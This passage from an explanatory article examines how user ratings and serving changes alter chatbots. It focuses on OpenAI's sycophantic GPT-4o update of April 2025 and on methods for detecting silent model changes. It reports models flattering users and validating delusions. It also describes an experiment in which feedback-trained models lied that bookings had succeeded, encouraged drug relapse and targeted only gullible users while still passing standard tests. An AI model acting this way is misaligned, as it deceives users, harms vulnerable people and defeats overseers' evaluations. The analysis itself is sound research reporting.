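The remaining fault affected the choice of the next word. The model gives every word a probability, and the software discards the unlikely ones before drawing at random from the rest. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the likely words, and a bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. For example, if the weights give "2025" a probability of 0.7, "2021" 0.2, and other years 0.1 in total, dropping "2025" means that the wrong year, 2021, will come up two times out of three (0.2 ÷ 0.3), even though the weights have not changed.

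Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. User reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different models and platforms. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists the API, the Claude website and Claude Code among the affected services. Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately lowered quality to save resources. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can't verify this denial.

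### Telling the changes apart from outside

Finding out what changed requires asking the same question several times in each place, because answers vary by chance. If a chatbot used to give the right year in three chats out of ten, one right answer is weak evidence of a change. Without a change, five right answers in a row would happen only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024).

Using a fresh account also helps, as does sending the question through the API to a dated model version, which is one the firm offers under a fixed name or date. In the table, "old version" means the dated version available before the change. The patterns are typical but not certain.

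| How fast the change appears | In a fresh account? | In the API, with the old version? | Likely cause | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the next answer, in one chat only | No | No | Earlier text in that chat | Chance |
| In later chats on one account | No | No | Memory | Custom instructions; a trial version that only some accounts receive |
| Within hours, across the product | Yes | No | An edited system prompt, a new default setting or a filter in the app | A different model behind the app; a fault in the app's own software |
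| Suddenly, as refusals or answers that break off | Usually | Only if the filter covers the API | A new or stricter filter | A prompt edit; a model trained to refuse; a display fault |
| After a fixed number of turns, or after a pause | Yes, in a similar chat | Usually not | A length limit or a fault in handling earlier text | A model that copes badly with long chats |
| Suddenly, in some requests and not others | Sometimes | Often | A fault in the serving software | A gradual release; an unannounced change of model |
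| On the day the firm announces a new model | Yes | No, but it appears with the new version | Retrained weights | A prompt edit released on the same day |
| Suddenly, as a return to earlier behaviour | Yes | Only if the firm also changed the API | A rollback | A new edit with the same effect |

Dated versions are the best control available to outsiders, but they may still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may change its software or hardware, or even modify the model, without changing the version's name. The study's method detects changes using the probabilities that some APIs return with each word. These reveal much smaller changes than the text does, down to a single step of extra training. They also fluctuate slightly when nothing has changed, so the method compares many of them statistically.

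Detecting a change is easier than identifying it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, weight compression and system prompt edits among the possible changes to a deployed model, but its test has only two outcomes, changed or unchanged. A positive result therefore doesn't establish that a firm retrained its model, let alone that it used customers' chats to do so.

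*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could also hide a change by recognizing unusual test questions and sending only those to the model it claims to offer. The paper's own test is meant to resist this, but it is designed for models whose weights are public, because the tester needs a genuine copy for comparison. Outsiders have no such copy of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

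## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the pull towards flattery

The best-documented case of user feedback making a chatbot worse is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI retrained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two reports on the failure, so outsiders know a good deal about what changed and why, which is rare.

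Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or good for them. According to OpenAI's second report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

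By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday afternoon, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would probably follow later that day, Fortune reported.

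The version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's staff called the failed update HH and its predecessor, released in late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, but it later noted in the GPT-5 system card that prompts have a more limited effect on answers than post-training does.

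Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update, HH, was fully in service for only about three days, while the reporters describe ChatGPT encouraging some people's delusions throughout the spring and summer. The thumbs reward added in HH can't explain cases that involved other versions.

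### How a new reward can tip the balance

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, the model received several rewards based on whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behaviour), and whether users liked it. The relative weights of these rewards helped determine what kind of answer the model learned to give.

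The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary reward measured.

A toy example shows how this could happen. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. Suppose a user asks about opening the soggy cereal cafe, and the model writes two answers. The frank one warns that few people would pay for soggy cereal. It scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs. The flattering one praises the idea and scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is:

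total = (weight on primary × primary score) + (weight on thumbs × thumbs score)

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer gets a total reward of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, so training makes frank answers more likely. The table shows what happens as weight moves to the thumbs reward.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
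|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on the primary reward falls below 0.625, even though the answers and people's opinions of them stay the same. The middle row also suggests why testing each change separately might not help. If two changes each shift 0.05 of the weight, the frank answer still wins when staff test either one alone but loses when they combine them.

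OpenAI hedged its explanation, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the clearest way to isolate the reward's effect.

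Other accounts are more definite. OpenAI wrote in its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that staff who examined HH traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Both accounts fit the fuller explanation, but they leave out the update's other changes.

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o before April, too. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's second report, was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time. Yet OpenAI's first report lists thumbs ratings among the signals it uses to teach its models. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describe an earlier and larger source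 of preference data. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. People involved in the training called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. If the Journal's account is right, the thumbs reward in HH strengthened an existing pull towards flattery, which would also help explain why GG was sycophantic.

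### Why OpenAI's checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI checked each candidate model in several ways. It ran "offline" tests using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. Experienced staff chatted with the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test, and OpenAI compared their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

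None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

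The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But an A/B test of this kind offers little protection against a bad thumbs reward, because a model trained towards answers that get a thumbs-up will tend to do well in any test that counts them. The good result therefore partly measured what the model had been trained to do, but OpenAI treated it as independent evidence that the model was better.

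According to OpenAI, some of the staff who chatted with HH said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, managers released the model anyway because its measured results were good, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

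The decision is easier to understand from OpenAI's position. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that the company had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and notes that strange models are common during development and that relying on a qualitative judgment feels risky. A manager who delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. But in this case, the testers were judging something that none of the metrics measured.

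### Do people really prefer flattery?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people tend to reward agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read either a reply that approved of the person's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave them either an approving or a disapproving version.

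Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. People who got the approving version also trusted it more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The approving version had worse effects on participants' judgment. After the live chats, people who had used it rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" than those who had used the disapproving version, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the imagined disputes, 75 percent of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one.

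The comparison was stark, however. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the real conflicts were ambiguous, so participants may have had good reason to rate that chatbot lower. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to a fair and tactful answer. The researchers also measured ratings after only one session, and people who use a flattering chatbot regularly might come to value it more or tire of it.

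Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. They report that, on ordinary requests for advice, the models approved 48 percent more than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because their chart uses a human rate of 39 percent as the baseline, which would put the average model at about 87 percent. The figure counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's answers. On 2,000 forum posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

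These results fit the idea that firms have trained their models towards flattery, but they can't prove it, since the study didn't train any models. Even a gap of half a point on a seven-point scale can be enough to push a model towards flattery, because training reinforces whichever answer scores higher. The gap in the toy example was only 0.02.

### Training on simulated thumbs

An earlier experiment did train models on user ratings, though from simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then repeated the process with the new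 version. Meta and Cursor follow the same basic cycle with real users.

The model learned different behaviors for different tasks. In one, it had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use, and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

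Because not all users would reward such answers, the researchers varied the share who did so in the therapy-like conversations, down to 2 percent. The background text described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour among the 2 percent and behaved properly with everyone else. It did so even when the researchers left out the statement that the users were gullible, because other details in the text still distinguished the two groups.

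This result is worrying for a firm that relies on averages, because if a model treats 98 percent of users well, an A/B test may show only that people like it. Standard tests may not help much either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public sets of sycophancy questions and one for toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

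The researchers also tried two ways to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

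It is unclear how far these results apply to ChatGPT. The researchers designed simulated users who would reward bad answers, and in the targeting experiment they gave the model a written description of each user. The main model was small and is now old, though similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. OpenAI combined thumbs ratings with several other rewards, and neither of its reports suggests that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable users. The experiment shows what training on ratings can produce when little else constrains the model. In a real product, memory could make targeting easier by giving the model a description of the user.

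### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI made more than a dozen promises in its two reports. It admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to announce even small updates. The table covers the promises most relevant to sycophancy.

| Promise, April and May 2025 | What happened later | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 | Yes, for GPT-5 |
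| Let behaviour problems block a release, even if A/B results look good | OpenAI referred to an internal bar for sycophancy | Partly confirmed; no known case of a blocked release |
| Offer several default personalities | They arrived with GPT-5 | Yes |
| Look for problems beyond sycophancy | OpenAI updated ChatGPT's handling of emotional distress in October 2025 | Yes, at least in part |
| Give long-term satisfaction much more weight | Staff received a target for daily users in October 2025 | Unclear |
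| In some cases, let volunteers test a model before release (an "alpha" phase) | No clear public evidence | Unclear |
| Explore democratic input on default behaviour | No clear public evidence | Unclear |

The best evidence concerns GPT-5, for which OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward during training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

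These are large improvements, but OpenAI both trained the model against a sycophancy score and chose how to measure the result. If similar graders did both jobs, the model may have learned partly to avoid what those graders detect. Outside tests provide some reassurance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

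For its October update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, answers that fell short of its intended behaviour became 65 to 80 percent less common. That work dealt with people in distress, so the results provide little evidence of whether ChatGPT still flatters users in other settings, for example by overpraising a business plan.

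The new personalities are a less convincing remedy. OpenAI says they all "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy" (Dataconomy, 2025). But choosing a personality mostly changes the style of an answer, and a brisk chatbot can still tell users they were right to stop speaking to their sister. Cheng and colleagues found that whether the style was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how approval affected people's judgment.

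Users kept asking for warmth, and some found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. With this goal, OpenAI still had a strong reason to please users in the short term. That doesn't prove the company broke its promise about long-term satisfaction, since people may also return to a chatbot because it is useful.

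OpenAI then made some concessions. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company also let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. When OpenAI prepared to shut GPT-4o down in February 2026, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it.

Evidence on more recent models is mixed. After users complained that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, a reporter for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways of getting it to do so and came to a different conclusion, though five informal tests can't settle the matter. A Stanford study of language models in general points the other way. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian article by Губайловский from November 2026, reports that nearly half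 of the known weaknesses the Stanford team checked had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but that agreeing too readily with the user was one of three that had grown worse.

Sycophancy also varies by subject, so a single score can obscure large differences. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison reports that the classifier found it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

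### The case for keeping users' ratings

OpenAI did not conclude that it should stop using thumbs ratings. In its second report, it called them "often useful" and said that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A user may be the only person who knows that an answer didn't address the request or that the suggested code failed. On BlenderBot, too, dislikes were more informative than likes.

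Users also exposed the fault in HH. The model had passed OpenAI's tests, but within two days of its full release the company had enough complaints and other signals to see the problem. User feedback can therefore be valuable for finding problems even when it is a poor target for training.

Giving up user ratings wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter, either. Williams and colleagues argue that a model can also learn to exploit paid raters, who have limited knowledge and biases of their own. They see an important difference, which is that a paid rater usually judges a stranger's conversation, so the model has no information about the rater and can't adapt its answer to that person's weaknesses. Users rate their own conversations, in which they may have spent an hour telling the chatbot about themselves.

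Firms can keep the ratings but limit their influence, as Meta did when it used predicted thumbs-ups to select answers but not in reinforcement learning. They can also add a reward that discourages flattery, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. In the last row of the toy example, the flattering answer scored 0.66 and the frank one 0.64. If a sycophancy grader took 0.1 off the flattering answer's score, it would fall to 0.56 and the frank answer would again score higher, even with the thumbs reward still in place. This works only for flattery that the grader can detect. In the booking experiment, the filter caught the lie about the ticket but missed the remark about the weather.

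## Feedback from an unrepresentative few

Even if every rating were careful and honest, a firm could misjudge what its users want, because most users never rate anything. Users of Meta AI put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of its messages. If the people who click want something different from everyone else, training on their clicks will move the model towards their tastes. Statisticians call this selection bias, an error that arises when the people in a sample differ systematically from those outside it. Collecting more clicks from the same kinds of people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

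### Who clicks

Firms publish little about which users give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both relationships were weak (0.17 and 0.15, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). About a third of the 78 people who had used none of ChatGPT's three feedback options said they hadn't known they could give feedback.

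The survey can't show how large the gap is among users in general. The researchers recruited participants through their own social media accounts, forums for AI enthusiasts and a paid survey site. In the sample, 84 percent had given feedback at least once, more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 percent were men. Cooper and Zafiroglu say the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor those who give feedback.

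ChatGPT's users have also changed since then. The largest study of them is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of the messages, according to the news article *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share in the first quarter of 2026, but that older users' share was growing.

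These figures describe users and messages, not ratings, so they can't show whether users who rate responses resemble those who don't. They do show that feedback can go out of date. A firm that reused ratings from January 2024 would learn from a group with far fewer women than its current users, if names are a good guide to gender.

### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people each receive one answer from a chatbot, and 90,000 of them are occasional users and 10,000 are heavy users. The heavy users are more likely to like the answer and more likely to click. For now, assume that within each group, people who like the answer are as likely to click as people who don't.

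| | Occasional users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who click | 0.2 percent | 5 percent | |
| Clicks | 180 | 500 | 680 |
| Share who approve | 30 percent | 80 percent | |
| Thumbs-up | 54 | 400 | 454, or 67 percent of clicks |
| Users who approve | 27,000 | 8,000 | 35,000, or 35 percent of users |

The firm sees about 67 percent approval when the true figure is 35 percent. Heavy users are a tenth of all users but supply almost three quarters of the clicks, so a reward model trained on these clicks would learn mostly what heavy users like.

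If the firm knows each group's click rate, it can correct the estimate by weighting. One click from an occasional user stands for 500 people (1 ÷ 0.002), while one from a heavy user stands for 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). The estimate becomes:

(54 × 500 + 400 × 20) ÷ 100,000 = 35,000 ÷ 100,000 = 35 percent

The firm can use the same weights in training by counting each occasional user's click 25 times as much as a heavy user's. The weights also add noise, because the corrected estimate depends largely on 180 clicks. Chance alone could easily move it by 6 percentage points in either direction.

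Weighting fails if people who dislike an answer are less likely to click than people who like it. Suppose that occasional users who approve click 0.375 percent of the time and those who disapprove click 0.125 percent of the time. The group's overall click rate is still 0.2 percent, and it produces the same 180 clicks, but about 101 of them are thumbs-up instead of 54. Using the same weights as before, the firm would estimate about 59 percent, when the true figure is still 35.

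The firm couldn't detect this error from the clicks alone, because they would look the same if 56 percent of occasional users approved and everyone in the group were equally likely to click. To tell the two cases apart, the firm needs to hear from people who didn't click. It also can't safely assume the direction of the bias, since unhappy users may be more likely to respond. In the written replies that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, complaints far outnumbered praise.

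The firm also has to decide whether to represent people or messages. If each heavy user received ten answers and each occasional user one, users would approve of about 56 percent of all answers, although only 35 percent of users were satisfied. Both figures are correct, but training a model to raise the first would give heavy users more influence.

### What people are doing when they click

Some kinds of conversation attract more feedback than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta AI clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 percent of messages. People may use Meta AI differently, but a firm that learned from hearts on a product like ChatGPT could adjust its model to suit a small part of what people do with it.

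Approval may also vary by topic. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to judge from users' messages whether an exchange had gone well. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a marketing blog post, reports that good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than 7 to 1 in self-expression, but by only 2.7 to 1 in technical help and 1.7 to 1 in work with images and other media. If users switched from technical questions to self-expression, the firm's average rating would rise even if the model stayed the same.

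These labels, however, are an unreliable measure of satisfaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post about the study, reports that human raters' agreement on them was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Praise can have opposite meanings in different groups of users. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests, for example how specific they were. In WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality. In the LMSYS collection, where people were testing chatbots, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality, because many came from users trying to get around the model's safety rules. A firm that pooled praise from both groups would be rewarding its model for quite different things.

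Feedback in replies also comes disproportionately from long conversations. Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of the messages users sent late in long chats, while someone who asks one question and leaves sends no reply that could contain it.

Written comments also have a narrow focus. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system, report on their own use of it or point out technical faults. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive, apart from miscellaneous reasons. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue the feedback design encourages this, since each person comments privately on one chatbot answer and can't discuss the feedback with other users or revise it later.

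### Opted-out users and business customers

When people opt out of training, a firm can't train on most of their conversations but may still train on the ones they rate. Among these users, it can learn only from those who give ratings.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says the company's usage statistics exclude opted-out users, people who give their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts it has deactivated or banned. People discussing a medical problem or confidential work have more reason to opt out or delete a chat, so the training data may contain too few such conversations. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI's usage reports don't include how many people opt out or what they use ChatGPT for.

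Business conversations are mostly missing as well, because firms exclude them from training by default. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers only personal plans and warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". Personal accounts partly make up for this, since about 30 percent of their use in 2025 was for work.

But businesses may use chatbots differently from individuals. Anthropic's third Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, found that API customers were much more likely than consumers to automate tasks, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. When a program sends a thousand invoices to a model overnight, no one is there to press thumbs-down if the model misreads one. An AI firm that learns only from consumers' clicks may never find out about such errors.

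Users also differ from one chatbot to another. The same article reports that people used Claude overwhelmingly for computational and mathematical tasks, whereas programming made up 4.2 percent of the messages in the ChatGPT study. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only messages it could match to job tasks. Even so, feedback typical of one firm's users could be unusual among another's.

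### Languages and the Hindi case

By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active adult users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A firm may still have too little feedback in some languages. If speakers of a language clicked as often as everyone else, and that language accounted for one message in a thousand, it would have supplied only about 100 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set.

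A model can serve speakers of one language badly, as Meta's character chatbots did with Hindi. Nie and colleagues found that the model sometimes answered Hindi messages in English or added an English translation that nobody had requested. They also found that the reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi messages.

A bias like this can reinforce itself. Suppose a user asks in Hindi when the president took office, and the model writes two correct answers, one in Hindi and one in English. The reward model scores the English answer higher, so that answer enters the training set as a good example, and the next version is more likely to answer Hindi speakers in English. Adding more Hindi conversations to the sample would then just produce more bad examples.

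Meta therefore corrected the reward model as well as the chatbot. It collected extra comparisons to remove the reward model's bias, and built training examples from failures in live traffic. On a test set of deliberately difficult cases, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 percent, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4 to 1.1 percent. Because the cases were chosen for difficulty, the 75 percent isn't an estimate of how often Hindi speakers ran into the problem. The researchers don't report how much Hindi the original training data contained, so a shortage of it is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

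### People who have stopped using the product

Dissatisfied users may leave, and then the firm gets no more feedback from them. Han and colleagues found that new Meta AI users had 7 percent lower odds of still being active one to two weeks later when the share of their first-day messages with a thumbs-down was 10 percentage points higher. The study controlled for how much people had used the chatbot that day, but this is still a correlation.

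A model can look better than it is when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like a chatbot and 400 don't. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, approval among those who remain rises from 60 to 75 percent, although the model is the same and nobody has changed their mind. If the firm then trains on the remaining users' conversations, it will learn less about why the others left.

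Reports of growing use can have the same weakness. OpenAI found that people sent 50 percent more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. The company left out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account, and it doesn't explain in its note on the method how it counted those who quit later. If it left them out too, the average could have risen partly because light users had quit.

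A firm can avoid this problem in an A/B test by counting everyone it assigned to each version, including those who leave. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't add the missing people's conversations to the training data. Clicks also exclude people who have never used the chatbot, even if it affects them, such as when their employer or teacher relies on it. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that people must use ChatGPT before they can give feedback through its interface.

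### Balancing the sample

Meta partly addressed the problem by matching its sample to real traffic and having annotators do the judging. A conversation could be included whether or not the user had clicked, so differences in click rates mattered much less than in the worked example. But heavy users still have more conversations that could be sampled, and people who have stopped using the chatbot have none.

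A sample that matches traffic also reproduces its imbalances. If one celebrity character accounts for a fifth of all chats, it will also make up a fifth of the sample, and the model may learn to make every character sound like that one. Meta therefore limited each character to 3 percent of the sampled conversations. In this example, the cap would cut the celebrity's share from 20 to 3 percent and raise the other characters' shares by about a fifth.

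The cap deliberately makes the sample less like real traffic, so a firm that uses both methods has to decide where to reflect what people do and where to protect less common uses. Nie and colleagues don't report testing the model with and without the cap, so its benefit is unknown. They also list no similar limit for each user, though one would address the problem of heavy users more directly.

### Paying people to judge

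To learn about people who don't click, a firm can recruit a panel and ask everyone in it. The panel needs a high response rate, because people who don't answer may differ from those who do. If 80 percent of a random sample responds and 30 percent of those approve, approval in the whole sample could be from 24 to 44 percent, depending on how the rest would have answered. That is still far more informative than ratings from 0.2 percent of users.

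An early large example is the PRISM project, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including groups chosen to resemble the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. People from different backgrounds tended to raise different topics, and the ranking of the models depended on whose scores the researchers counted. A firm that chooses a model using ratings from one country could therefore pick one that people elsewhere like less.

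PRISM focused on values and controversial issues, where the researchers expected disagreement, so its results may have little bearing on requests such as fixing a spreadsheet. Most of the conversations were also in English, so they provide limited evidence about other languages. Recruited panels also leave people out. Cooper and Zafiroglu could reach only people who had signed up for paid surveys on the site they used, and they invited only those who were fluent in English and had a good record on earlier tasks.

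Trained annotators can apply consistent standards and notice faults that users miss, but they may not share users' tastes. Han and colleagues argue for learning directly from users because annotators follow guidelines set by researchers, which may not reflect users' goals and values. The Hindi case supports this argument to some extent, since Meta's reward model learned mainly from paid annotators' choices and still favoured English.

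But their alternative has the same weakness, because so few users give hearts. Replacing annotators with users who click swaps one unrepresentative group for another, and the firm usually knows less about the second. It can ask annotators where they live and which languages they speak, then hire more people to fill the gaps, but it can't hire users who never click.

Annotators also disagree, and how a firm handles this affects whose preferences count. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers in a set drawn from user traffic. They trained reward models in three ways: on only the pairs where all three agreed, on every judgment including the conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. When they tested the main type of reward model on pairs with unanimous judgments, all three versions were right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent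 before this training. On a test that used one random judgment per pair, the scores were only 59 to 60 percent, hardly better than before training.

Nie and colleagues conclude that a firm needs unanimous judgments to measure progress reliably. That makes sense if disagreements are mostly mistakes, but some may reflect real differences in taste, and a test made up only of unanimous cases can't show whether the model is getting worse for a minority. In training, however, keeping the conflicting judgments did no measurable harm, so a firm can get a usable reward model without discarding outvoted annotators' views. The researchers tested this only for how engaging an answer was, and they caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

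## Feedback given to corrupt the model

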